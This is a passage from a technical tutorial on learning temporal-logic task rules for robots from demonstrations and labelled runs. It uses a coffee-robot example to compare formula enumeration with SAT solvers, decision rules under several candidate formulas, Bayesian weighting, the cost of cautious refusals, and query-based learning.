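| 7 | 8 | 8.82 s | 702 MB | 22.35 s | 486 MB |
| 7 | 9 | 70.2 s (one run) | 3,471 MB | 2 of 8 runs finished in 600 s | 579 MB |
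| 7 | 10 | not run | not run | 0 of 8 runs finished in 600 s | 709 MB |

The list was faster at every size, but its memory use grew much more steeply. With a limit of nine nodes, the list contained 31.4 million formulas, each taking about 100 bytes, excluding the 281 MB that even the smallest runs needed. Raising the limit from eight nodes to nine had made the list roughly eight times longer. If raising it to ten did the same, the list would require about 25 GB, more than the computer had.

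Although the solver ran out of time in 14 of the 16 runs at limits of nine and ten, in all 16 it had already found a formula equivalent to the true one. It spent the remaining time blocking other encodings of equivalent formulas, because it had to exclude every one before it could conclude that no inequivalent formula within the limit fit the data. For example, one of the formulas of size 7, G((a ∧ b) → X c), has 20 encodings at that size, and larger formulas with the same meaning add many more.

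These results therefore reflect one encoding as much as solvers in general. If the encoding had allowed only one numbering per formula, the solver would have had much less to block and the gap might have been smaller, but Roy and Huang didn't test this. They also used only three propositions, which favours listing formulas.

The two methods used almost the same number of labels, and both always identified the true formula at the limits where they finished every run. But listing returned the formula exactly as its author had written it in 85 of 100 runs, compared with 50 for the solver, which doesn't discard redundant forms. An equivalent formula accepts the same traces, but a longer or less natural version is harder for a person to check.

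### Choosing a representation

A list is the best default when there are only a few propositions and the formulas have up to about eight nodes. It takes seconds to build, and the program can then count how many formulas accept a run, rank them, or look for a trace that divides them evenly. The program should remove equivalent formulas before taking a vote, so that a formula written in several forms isn't counted several times.

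If the rules are larger, a solver is a better choice for judging particular runs. It can show that a run is undetermined by finding a single formula that disagrees, without listing the version space. Proving that no such formula exists is harder, because the solver must rule out the whole class. A program with a time limit should therefore treat an unfinished search as "unknown", not as agreement.

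Template miners suit long logs with many kinds of event, when the user knows the form of the rule and has mostly good runs. For conjunctions of conditions from a fixed list, Haussler's two steps work directly from the labelled traces, so the program doesn't need a list of formulas or a solver. If the sample is final and any formula that fits will do, a learner that merges formulas is usually fastest. If more labels may arrive, the user should keep the traces and rerun that learner from the beginning.

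A program could also combine the list and the solver. It could list every formula with up to eight nodes that fits the sample and use that list for most decisions. Before treating a risky run as certainly acceptable, it could use the solver to check whether any formula with nine or ten nodes fits the sample and rejects that run.

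## Choosing actions while several formulas remain

A program that keeps several formulas can work out which runs they all accept, but the robot still has to choose one run. After its first three labels, the coffee robot has three formulas left. Suppose it gives each a weight, its estimated probability of being the right one: 0.6 for F office, 0.25 for F office ∧ F coffee, and 0.15 for F office ∧ (not-office U coffee), which requires coffee before the office.

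The robot usually starts 3 moves from the office and 4 from the coffee machine, and the office and the machine are 4 moves apart. (A move is a unit of travel, not a step of a trace.) The robot can go straight to the office in 3 moves, go to the office and then fetch coffee in 7, or fetch coffee and then go to the office in 8.

### Six decision rules

Below, V is the version space, w(φ) is the weight of formula φ, and P(φ | π) is the probability that plan π produces a run that φ accepts. If the robot's actions always have their intended effects, this probability is 0 or 1.

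- Satisfy every formula: choose the cheapest plan with P(φ | π) = 1 for every φ in V. This is the unanimity rule.
- Maximise the worst-case probability: choose the plan with the largest value of min P(φ | π), taking the minimum over all φ in V.
- Maximise the total weight satisfied: choose the plan with the largest value of Σ w(φ) P(φ | π), summing over V.
- Minimise expected regret: choose the plan with the smallest value of Σ w(φ) [u*(φ) − u(π, φ)]. Here u(π, φ) is the value of plan π if φ is the right rule, and u*(φ) is the value of the best plan for φ.
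- Satisfy most of the weight: set a tolerated risk δ, collect formulas from the most probable down until their weights add up to at least 1 − δ, and choose the cheapest plan that satisfies all of them.
- Stop and ask: get another label before acting.

Fetching coffee first satisfies all three of the robot's formulas, so the robot does this under the unanimity, worst-case and total-weight rules. With a tolerated risk of 0.1, it must also satisfy all three formulas, so it fetches coffee first. With a tolerated risk of 0.2, satisfying F office and F office ∧ F coffee is enough, and the robot goes to the office and then fetches coffee. With a tolerated risk of 0.4, it goes straight to the office.

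Regret depends on how success and failure are scored. Suppose a successful run earns 10 points and each move subtracts one. In the last column, a run that violates the right rule also loses 10 points.

| Plan | Moves | Weight satisfied | Expected value | Expected value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | −1 |
| Office, then coffee | 7 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Coffee, then office | 8 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |

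Without the penalty, the robot does best on average by going straight to the office, although it has a 40 per cent chance of failing. The penalty makes fetching coffee first the better plan. The two plans do equally well on average at a penalty of 2.5 points, and any larger penalty favours fetching coffee first.

Minimising expected regret always gives the same choice as maximising expected value, because the best value for each formula doesn't depend on the plan. Minimising the largest regret is a different rule, because it ignores the weights. Without the penalty, the largest regret is 6 points for going straight to the office, 9 for office then coffee, and 5 for coffee then office, so this rule chooses coffee then office.

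With these weights, going to the office and then fetching coffee is not the best plan on average for any penalty. A robot with a tolerated risk of 0.2 still chooses it, accepting a further 15 per cent chance of failure to save one move. A fixed risk level is easy to state and audit, but it doesn't account for how few extra moves a safer plan would take.

The same numbers can be used to work out when the robot should ask which rule is right. If it knew, it could take the best plan for that rule, worth 7, 3 or 2 points, for an average of 0.6 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 = 5.25. A complete answer is therefore worth up to 2.25 points to the robot without the penalty, and up to 3.25 with it. If asking would lose the robot more points than that, it should act on what it already knows.

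The worst-case rule becomes useful when actions can fail. If the coffee machine is out of order one time in five, no plan is certain to satisfy all three rules, so a strict unanimity rule leaves the robot with no plan to choose. The worst-case rule chooses trying the machine first, because that plan satisfies each rule with probability at least 0.8, while the other two plans never satisfy the rule that requires coffee first.

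### One good run satisfies every formula

If the sample contains a positive trace, every formula in V accepts that trace by definition, so repeating the demonstration satisfies the whole version space. Without a positive trace, the remaining formulas can conflict, which would make the unanimity rule useless. For example, F office and (F wet ∧ G not-office) both reject the trace {coffee}, but no run satisfies both.

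The unanimity rule also guarantees that a run is acceptable if every remaining formula accepts it, provided the labels are correct and the class contains the right rule. This guarantee doesn't depend on the weights or on where the traces came from, so it still holds under changes that invalidate the statistical bound for a single formula. For example, a unanimous verdict stays correct if somebody moves the coffee machine to another floor or a planner searches for the optimal run.

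However, the robot may not be able to repeat a demonstration. Suppose it is switched on in the office, without coffee. No run from there satisfies the formula that requires coffee first, so no plan satisfies all three formulas. The robot can stay in the office, which satisfies only F office, or make 4 moves to fetch coffee, which also satisfies F office ∧ F coffee. Staying is worth 6 points and fetching coffee is worth 4.5. With the 10-point penalty, the values are 2 and 3, so fetching coffee is better. A unanimity rule can't choose between these plans, so it needs one of the other rules or a person as a fallback.

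A larger class causes the same difficulty in ordinary situations. If the class allows four nodes, it includes coffee ∧ F office, which fits the sample but rejects every run that starts away from the machine. The robot then can't satisfy every formula from its usual starting point, even though nobody intended to require starting at the machine. Under unanimity, one implausible formula can block a plan, no matter how little weight the formula has.

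*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the demonstration {p}{p}{p} fits G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ XX p. The last formula just spells out the three steps. Any run of three or more steps with p true throughout satisfies all three formulas. If the class of formulas can also describe the end of a trace, it contains one that accepts only {p}{p}{p}, and the robot must copy the demonstration exactly to satisfy every remaining formula.

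With the twelve rules, a cautious coffee robot can still choose among 310 short traces, but with all of LTLf it can only repeat one of its two demonstrations.

### Where the weights come from

Since every formula in the version space fits the labels, the weights have to come from somewhere else.

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues compute weights for conjunctions of the form the coffee robot uses. They multiply each conjunction's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations, and approximate the resulting distribution with 10,000 samples. The prior gives each possible subtask, and each condition that must always hold, a 0.8 probability of being included. For the orderings, the user chooses one of three priors: a single fixed sequence, several separate sequences, or a set of branching trees.

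Each condition in a rule doubles the likelihood of a good run, which favours restrictive rules. In the 2021 extension, Shah and colleagues added negative examples. A rule with N conditions gains a factor of 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) for each negative trace it rejects. This factor slightly favours short rules, because they have fewer ways to fail.

With equal priors, this gives F office a factor of 4 for the robot's two good runs and 2 for the bad one, which multiply to 8. The other two rules have two conditions each and get 16 × 4/3, or about 21.3. The weights are then 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, compared with 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 in the earlier example. With these weights, fetching coffee first is the best plan even without a penalty. The same three traces therefore lead to opposite actions depending on whether short rules or restrictive rules are preferred.

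Shah and colleagues compared their restrictive likelihood with a neutral one that treats all fitting rules alike. In a simulated task with four places to visit in a fixed order, the neutral likelihood put more probability on simple formulas that were true of every demonstration but uninformative. The restrictive likelihood recovered more of the true rule and concentrated probability on fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated.

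They also recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with up to eight items. The inferred and true rules shared more than 90 per cent of the conditions that appeared in either. After all 71 demonstrations, however, the most probable formula had one extra condition, that the fork goes down before the spoon, which four of the demonstrations violated. A version space would have dropped this formula at the first violation, but the probabilistic model only lowers a formula's weight after each violation.

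A demonstrator's effort can also supply weights. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger. If the task were only to reach the charger, the detour would be surprising. The method looks for a run whose label, acceptable or unacceptable, could be changed to make the demonstration less surprising. Here it might conjecture that going straight from the water to the charger is unacceptable. It then samples a task that fits the conjectured labels, and repeats. In the paper's experiments, one or two demonstrations were enough to identify a task.

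People can also supply the preference in words. Gupta and colleagues' tool, Janaka, uses a language model to turn a person's explanation into candidate formulas, then a constraint solver to repair the ones that fit the demonstrations badly. In tests with GPT-4, this combination produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies.

### Planning with a weighted set

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, define four criteria for choosing actions using such weights. "Most likely" follows only the most probable formula, which amounts to committing. "Maximum coverage" satisfies as many formulas as possible, ignoring their weights. "Chance constrained" keeps the most probable formulas up to a risk level δ and maximises the weight satisfied among them. "Minimum regret" scores a run by the total weight of the formulas it satisfies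 minus the weight of those it violates. Despite its name, this is the total-weight rule, and it ignores the best value available under each formula.

To plan for several formulas at once, the robot has to remember what each one still requires. For the coffee robot's three rules, the possibilities are:

| So far | F office | F office ∧ F coffee | Coffee before office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | needs office | needs both | needs coffee, then office |
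| Coffee only | needs office | needs office | needs office |
| Office only | satisfied | needs coffee | failed |
| Office, then coffee | satisfied | satisfied | failed |
| Coffee, then office | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The three rules have 2, 4 and 4 states, which would give 32 combinations if the rules were independent. Because they overlap, only the five in the table can occur. Shah and colleagues build the reachable combinations step by step from the start and pair them with the states of the robot's environment. This produces a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the best next action depends only on the current state, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find a plan. In the worst case, the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

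A later paper on the same approach, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), illustrates the result with a fork, a bowl and a plate. For two formulas with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the run that best satisfies them places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone.

The criteria differ most when formulas conflict. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated examples, two formulas with weights 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a location, and a third with weight 0.8 requires it. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas and violates the probable one, while the total-weight rule does the opposite. Counting formulas is reasonable if each comes from a different person whose wishes matter equally, as Shah and colleagues suggest. It is a poor choice for a version space built by listing formulas, because an idea that can be written in many inequivalent ways would be counted many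 times.

A worst-case rule would favour randomising here, because any fixed plan is certain to violate at least one of the three formulas. If the robot tosses a coin between a run that satisfies the first two and a run that satisfies the third, each formula has a one-half probability of being satisfied. But the expected weight satisfied falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so randomising helps only someone who doesn't trust the weights.

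Shah and colleagues used the dinner table for a more realistic test. They took the weights that the earlier model had learned from 30 demonstrations, because these were the most uncertain. The weights covered 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. The robot had to place eight objects, with the dinner plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, which leaves 6,720 valid sequences. The team ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a robot arm.

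| Criterion | Formulas used | Combined formula states | Violations in 20,000 simulations | Violations in 20 robot runs | Different sequences in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 0 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 0 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 0 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 8 | 10,215 |

The robot that committed to the most probable formula broke the true rule in half of the simulations. That formula lacked one of the ordering conditions, and a robot that left the order of two objects to chance would break the rule about that often. Keeping three formulas removed almost all of the violations, even though the true formula was not among them, presumably because at least one of the others contained the missing condition. A short list of probable formulas can therefore prevent most of the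 violations that the whole set prevents, with about a ninth of the formula states.

Caution had unusually little downside in this experiment, because placing the dishes in a stricter order takes no more actions than placing them in any other order. The cautious policies lost only variety. The coffee robot, by contrast, has to make five extra moves to satisfy its strictest rule. The dinner-table results are good evidence that committing to one probable formula is risky, but they don't show how much is lost through caution when the stricter rule takes more work.

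### Staying safe under every consistent constraint

So far the propositions have had known meanings, but a real robot might also have to learn the edges of the region where "at the coffee machine" is true. Suppose the region is a single interval along a corridor, and the robot has learned that the proposition is true at 2 and 3 metres and false at 1 and 5 metres. Every interval that fits contains all points between 2 and 3 metres, and none contains a point at or below 1 metre or at or above 5. The robot therefore doesn't need to know where the edges are. It should stop between 2 and 3 metres if it must reach the machine, and stay at or below 1 metre or at or above 5 if it must avoid it.

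In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) apply this idea to robot arms and drones. If the formula's structure is known, their method can extract positions that are certain to satisfy a proposition, or certain to violate it, under every choice of region that fits the demonstrations. They developed the method from *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020). They use only good runs because bad ones can be unsafe to demonstrate.

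Chou and colleagues do without negative examples by assuming that the demonstrator tries to keep costs low. If a demonstration costs c and is within a fraction s of the lowest possible cost, then any feasible run that costs less than c/(1 + s) must violate the rule, because otherwise the demonstration would fall outside that margin. Their program proposes a formula and searches for a run below this cost that the formula accepts. If it finds one, it rejects the formula and adds the run as a negative example.

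For the coffee robot, suppose that somebody starts from the robot's usual position, fetches coffee and then goes to the office, in 8 moves. What this shows depends on how efficient the demonstrator is:

- If the demonstration is within 10 per cent of the lowest cost, any run of fewer than 7.3 moves must be unacceptable. This rules out F office, which accepts a 3-move run, and F office ∧ F coffee, which accepts a 7-move run. Only the rule that requires coffee first remains.
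- If it is within 20 per cent, the limit is 6.7 moves. F office is still ruled out, but F office ∧ F coffee remains.
- F office survives only if the demonstrator might have taken more than two and a half times as many moves as necessary.

An assumption about effort can therefore replace several negative labels, but a small change in the assumption changes the answer. Chou and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator repeat the task and estimating the least possible effort from the spread of the results. This wouldn't reveal a habit, so someone who always picks up coffee first because they want one themselves would look efficient and teach the robot the wrong rule.

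By default, the program commits to the shortest formula that passes the test. It can also go on to return others, and a user can ask for the most restrictive first. Ordering the formulas exactly by restrictiveness would require many entailment checks, so the program uses a rough score in which "and" counts as more restrictive than "or".

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot arm, which carried a tin of soup in an open box, kept it level to avoid spills, and then delivered a second item. The 2026 survey by Tumova and colleagues uses this method and the 2018 model of Shah and colleagues as its two examples of learning LTL formulas from demonstrations.

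### How often a cautious learner has to refuse

A robot that acts only when all the remaining formulas give the same verdict must refuse to act whenever the verdicts differ. How often it refuses depends on the class of formulas and the order in which the runs arrive.

Li, Littman and Walsh studied learners of this kind in 2008 under the name "knows what it knows" learning. For each new case, the learner must either give the correct answer or say that it doesn't know, and it receives the label only when it says it doesn't know. If a finite class H contains the right formula, the learner can answer when all the remaining formulas agree and say it doesn't know otherwise. Each label it receives rules out at least one formula but never the right one, so the learner says it doesn't know at most |H| − 1 times.

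A learner can instead follow the majority of the remaining formulas. Each time the majority is wrong, the label rules out at least half of the remaining formulas, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For a class of 5.1 million formulas, that is at most 22 mistakes, compared with up to 5,099,999 refusals.

For the coffee robot's twelve rules, the limits are 11 refusals and 3 mistakes. The robot can actually refuse at most 9 times, because the rules distinguish only ten kinds of trace and all accept one of those kinds. It reaches 9 if the strictest rule is right and the runs arrive in this order: {wet}, an empty step, {office}{wet}, {office}, {coffee}{wet}, {coffee}, {office}{coffee}{wet}, {office}{coffee} and {coffee}{wet}{office}. All nine runs are unacceptable, and the rules that remain when each one arrives disagree about it. A majority vote that treats ties as rejections gets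 all nine right.

This makes voting look much better, but its limit is on mistakes, while the cautious learner's is on refusals. A refusal takes up a person's time, while a mistake may spill a drink or injure someone. The limit on mistakes also assumes that the robot learns of each one, whereas a cautious learner needs a label only when it asks for one. If nobody tells the voting robot that a run was unacceptable, it removes no formulas and can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

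Both limits hold for the worst order of runs. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, usually assumes that examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A learner may then be able to answer most cases without ever being wrong, and the question is how many examples it needs to do so.

Take any set of formulas that disagree with one another on more than a fraction ε of new traces. For this set to be the version space after m random traces, none of the m traces can be one on which its members disagree, because they all match every label. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). A class H has at most 2^|H| subsets that could be the version space. With probability at least 1 − δ, the formulas therefore agree on all but a fraction ε of new traces if

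m ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a bound of this form in 2010. For the twelve rules and ε = δ = 0.05, it gives 227 traces, compared with 110 for the guarantee that any one consistent formula is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. For 5.1 million formulas, it gives about 71 million traces, compared with 369 for the single-formula guarantee.

The larger figure is pessimistic, since most subsets of a class cannot be version spaces. But there is a real gap when each formula is wrong on a small and different set of traces, because any one of them is a good classifier while together they disagree about a large share of traces. Reaching a 5 per cent error rate therefore takes far less data than reaching certainty on 95 per cent of cases.

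### The alignment case for conservative behaviour

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a particular reason to want certainty. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes eight research topics, two of which correspond closely to uses of a version space. "Inductive ambiguity identification" means detecting cases that the training data leave undetermined and telling people about them. "Conservative concepts" are useful concepts that exclude highly unusual examples and borderline cases.

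They are concerned with systems that search for actions, where the runs that a goal wrongly accepts may be the easiest to produce. One example is the idle run that satisfies F not-coffee.

F office accepts 500 of the 584 short traces. If the right rule for the coffee robot is coffee before the office, 190 of those 500 are unacceptable. A planner that chose among the 500 at random would be wrong 38 per cent of the time. But the planner looks for the run that takes the least effort, which goes straight to the office, so from the robot's usual starting point it is wrong every time. If F office is right and the robot follows the stricter rule, it passes up 190 acceptable runs but never makes an unacceptable one. A rule that is too general therefore leads a planner to commit violations, while one that is too specific leads it to waste effort or refuse a job.

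There are good objections to making this a general policy. Refusing to act can do harm. For example, a robot that carries medicine shouldn't stand still because two formulas disagree about which corridor to use. Conservative behaviour also requires a safe run to fall back on, which a robot in a new situation may not have. With a very rich class of formulas, the only conservative plan is to copy a demonstration. Taylor and colleagues' requirement that the concept stay useful is therefore hard to meet, and a version space meets it only if somebody has chosen a suitable class.

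A unanimous verdict is also certain only about events that the formulas' propositions can describe. The coffee robot's propositions are coffee, office and wet. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way, the trace doesn't record it, and all three rules accept the run. Anyone who relies on a unanimous verdict should therefore check the list of propositions as carefully as the labels.

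## Asking questions that reduce the set

When the remaining formulas disagree about a run, the robot can ask somebody whether that run would be acceptable. The answer adds one more labelled trace to the data. The person only has to judge behaviour, so this suits people who know what they want but can't write it in temporal logic.

### Comparing a formula with a rival

Roy and Huang build their learner around such questions. A teacher, meaning whoever answers, labels a few starting traces, and the program collects the formulas that fit. It then repeats five steps:

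1. Take a consistent formula as the hypothesis (at first, the smallest one) and pick another as its rival.
2. Look for a distinguishing trace, which one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
3. If there is none, the two formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and delete every formula that misclassifies it.
5. If this deletes the hypothesis, put the rival in its place.

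The loop ends when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

After its first three labels, the coffee robot has three rules left. The smallest, F office, becomes the hypothesis, with F office ∧ F coffee as its rival. The shortest trace that separates them is {office}, in which the robot arrives without coffee. Suppose the teacher wants coffee first and labels this trace negative. That eliminates F office, so F office ∧ F coffee becomes the hypothesis, and its only rival is F office ∧ (not-office U coffee). The shortest trace that separates these two is {office}{coffee}, in which the robot fetches the coffee after reaching the office. The teacher labels this trace negative too, which leaves one rule after two questions.

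### Searching for a distinguishing trace

The program first tries a fixed pool of short traces. With three propositions, the pool contains every trace of up to four steps, about 4,700 in total. If the two formulas agree on all of them, the program starts a complete search based on formula progression. Progression takes one step of a trace and rewrites the formula as a requirement on the remaining steps. For example, after the step {office}, F office becomes "true", and F office ∧ F coffee becomes F coffee.

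The search progresses both formulas together and tries shorter traces before longer ones. It stops when a run that ended at that point would satisfy one formula and violate the other. For the robot's last two rules, the search goes as follows. (Steps that also list wet give the same results, since neither rule mentions it.)

| Trace so far | What F office ∧ F coffee becomes | What F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) becomes | Result |
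|---|---|---|---|
| one empty step | unchanged | unchanged | This is the starting pair again, so there is nothing new to explore. |
| {coffee} | F office | F office | The two are now identical, so no continuation can separate them. |
| {coffee, office} | true | true | The two are identical here too. |
| {office} | F coffee | false | The two differ, but a run that ends here violates both, so the search continues. |
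| {office}{coffee} | true | false | Only the first rule accepts this trace, so the search returns it. |

Only finitely many pairs can arise, so the search either finds a shortest distinguishing trace or proves that the formulas are equivalent. In the worst case, the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the combined size of the formulas. In practice, most comparisons need only the pool of short traces. Roy and Huang also tried translating the formulas into automata, which produced the same questions but took up to 13 per cent longer.

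If the robot's surroundings limit what it can do, the search can also track the environment's state and follow only possible moves. The teacher then never has to judge an impossible run, but the questions cannot distinguish formulas that differ only on such runs. In the earlier example, where the coffee machine is in front of the only door, they cannot distinguish F office from the rule that requires coffee first. A user who expects the machine to move should also allow hypothetical questions, such as whether the robot may arrive without coffee.

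### How many questions it takes

Each question uses a trace that the two formulas classify differently, so either label rules out one of them, along with every formula equivalent to it. If the labels are correct, the right formula always stays. The learner therefore needs at most N − 1 questions to reduce N equivalence classes to one, or 11 for the coffee robot's twelve rules.

A question does much better if about half of the remaining formulas accept the trace, because either answer then removes about half of them. If this were always possible, about log₂ N questions would be enough. The twelve rules need only four:

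- {coffee}{wet}{office} violates only G not-wet, so the answer shows whether the rule includes that condition. This leaves six rules.
- {coffee} violates only F office, and the answer leaves three rules.
- {office}{coffee} violates only the ordering condition, so the answer shows whether coffee must come first.
- {office} violates both coffee conditions. If the order doesn't matter, the answer shows whether the robot needs coffee at all.

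No method can guarantee fewer than four, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight rules.

However, there may be no trace that divides the formulas evenly. Suppose each of n formulas accepts exactly one trace, and no two accept the same one. Then at most one formula accepts any trace we ask about, and a negative answer removes only that formula. In the worst case, finding the correct formula takes at least n − 1 questions, whichever traces we choose.

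### Tests with a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 known formulas, with a program as the teacher. For 20 of them, any trace over three propositions was possible. The other 16 described tasks in four simulated environments: an office building, a taxi route and two small grids with a key and a locked door. The learner attempted each formula five times, for a total of 100 runs on the first group and 80 on the second. Every run began with ten randomly generated traces.

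When the learner compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the right formula in all 180 runs, up to equivalence on the traces that were possible. With rivals in order of size, it used 16.2 labels on average on free traces and 12.5 in environments, including the ten initial traces. (Some environment runs used only five labels in total, presumably because the initial traces contained duplicates.)

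Halving gives a useful comparison for the free traces. The third column is the base-2 logarithm of the second.

| Size of right formula | Formulas generated, on average | Questions if each halved the set | Labels used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 55,800 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 19.0 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 3,944,000 | 21.9 | 20.9 |

Many of the generated formulas are equivalent, so halving the set with each question would take somewhat fewer questions than the third column shows. The learner still came close to halving without trying to divide the set evenly. A likely reason is that the program tests every remaining formula against each new label, not just the two it is comparing. Choosing rivals whose distinguishing traces divided the set most evenly lowered the average only from 16.2 labels to 15.7.

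Getting the labels therefore takes little work compared with building the set. One more node can make the set eight times larger, but this adds only about three questions if each question halves the set.

### Stopping too early

The order of rivals matters much more if the learner compares the hypothesis with only a few of them. In a second version, the learner tried only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round and stopped if none of them led to a question. The next table shows how often each version found the right formula, with the average number of labels in brackets.

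| Order of rivals | Free traces, three rivals | Free traces, all rivals | Environments, three rivals | Environments, all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 of 100 (15.5) | 100 of 100 (16.2) | 40 of 80 (8.7) | 80 of 80 (12.5) |
| Closest in behaviour first | 64 of 100 (13.5) | 100 of 100 (15.9) | 40 of 80 (8.6) | 80 of 80 (12.2) |
| Farthest in behaviour first | 100 of 100 (16.1) | 100 of 100 (16.1) | 41 of 80 (9.5) | 80 of 80 (12.5) |
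| Most even split first | 100 of 100 (15.7) | 100 of 100 (15.7) | 64 of 80 (10.6) | 80 of 80 (12.4) |

Every failure occurred because the three rivals were equivalent to the hypothesis and so led to no question, although formulas further down the list did differ from it. Putting the closest formulas first makes such failures more likely, because another way of writing the same formula is as close as possible. Environments also make them more likely, since they restrict the possible runs. The full comparison discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run in environments, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. Discarding an equivalent rival takes computation but none of the teacher's time, so there is little reason to stop after three.

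A user can check for such failures by testing the final formula on random runs. If it passes 60 independent tests, the user can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is at most 5 per cent. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21.

The wrong formulas that escaped detection misclassified at most 0.2 per cent of random runs, so 300 tests have at most a 45 per cent chance of finding a mistake. A planner may still choose the rare runs on which the formula is wrong. The search for distinguishing traces finds these cases because it doesn't depend on how often a run occurs.

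### Asking why a run is wrong

A label marks a run as acceptable or unacceptable but doesn't explain why, so Roy and Huang also let the learner ask for hints. It first asks about the type of problem, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. It can then ask for a requirement that every acceptable run meets.

If the coffee robot's teacher says "you must bring coffee", that hint is the formula F coffee. It amounts to a negative label for every run without coffee, so it rules out F office without the robot asking a question. In one example, a robot had to deliver each object before picking up another. The hint "every pickup must be followed by a delivery" reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

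Across the experiment, searching first among formulas of the hinted type reduced the average number of labels by 10 per cent on free traces, from 16.2 to 14.6, and by 16 per cent in environments, from 12.5 to 10.5. It also cut the number of generated formulas by about a fifth. Where the teacher could state a specific requirement, the learner needed about two fewer labels per run, averaging 14.1 instead of 16.0 on free traces and 11.9 instead of 13.7 in environments. Using hints only to rank rivals barely changed the number of labels, but it helped the version that compared three rivals succeed in 64 of 80 environment runs instead of 40.

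These savings may be smaller in practice because, for specific requirements, the simulated teacher chose the strongest correct statement that matched a template, while a person might say something vaguer. A wrong hint can also exclude the right formula if the learner uses it to restrict the search.

### Correcting one formula at a time

A learner can also ask questions without keeping a version space. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a learner that keeps a single smallest formula. The learner asks the teacher whether this formula is equivalent to the right one. If not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a trace that the formula misclassifies. The learner adds this trace to the sample and searches for a new smallest formula.

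In the tests, a program acted as the teacher and found counterexamples by comparing automata. Six small formulas took between 5 and 11 examples each. For larger formulas, the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the formula's size, although the proven bound is exponential. Running time was more of a problem and rose sharply for formulas larger than size 8.

This approach uses few examples but is much harder for the teacher. To answer "Is F office right?", a person has to understand the formula and consider every run it accepts. Someone who doesn't think of a robot arriving without coffee may approve the formula, and learning then ends with the wrong rule. In the loop that compares rival formulas, the program itself generates that run, {office}, and queries the teacher about it.

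But a good counterexample can convey more than a label, because the teacher chooses it from all possible traces. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, study the earlier case of n formulas that each accept exactly one trace. A wrong hypothesis and the right formula disagree on only two traces, the one that each accepts. If the teacher picks one of these at random, half the time it is the trace that the right formula accepts, which identifies the formula immediately. A hostile teacher can always pick the other trace and force n − 1 rounds. Questions about labels can also take n − 1 rounds here, even with a perfectly helpful teacher.

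Braverman and colleagues prove that if counterexamples are random and the learner chooses its hypotheses carefully, the number of rounds is at most about logarithmic in the size of any finite class. In a simplified version of their argument, the learner picks the consistent formula that most often agrees with the majority of the remaining formulas, with traces weighted by their probability. A counterexample is a trace on which this hypothesis and the right formula disagree, so only one of them can agree with the majority there. Over all such traces, the hypothesis agrees with the majority at least as often as the right formula does. At least half the time, then, the right formula is not in the majority on the counterexample, and the counterexample's label removes at least half of the remaining formulas. For a class of 5.1 million formulas, this takes at most about 45 rounds on average.

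To choose its hypothesis this way, the learner has to know which other formulas still fit the data. Always proposing a smallest formula doesn't give the same guarantee. Keeping the version space can therefore help even when the user sees only one formula.

### Choosing among five candidates

Gavran and colleagues' program, LtlTalk, keeps only a short list of candidates, starting with five. It compares the two highest-ranked candidates and shows the user a short animated run on which they differ, set in as simple a world as possible. It repeats this until one candidate is left.

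On ten robot tasks, with five runs each, this took 2.4 questions on average. The right formula was already the top-ranked candidate in 15 of the 50 runs and was somewhere on the list in 38. The questions led to it in all 38 of those runs. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas had size 5, while the program searched only up to size 4.

In one of these two tasks, the robot had to collect an item from each of two places, in either order. Even with the higher limit of 5, LtlTalk returned a formula that required a particular order, because a single demonstration can show only one order. A second demonstration solved this. The coffee robot has a similar problem, since all its good runs happen to fetch coffee first.

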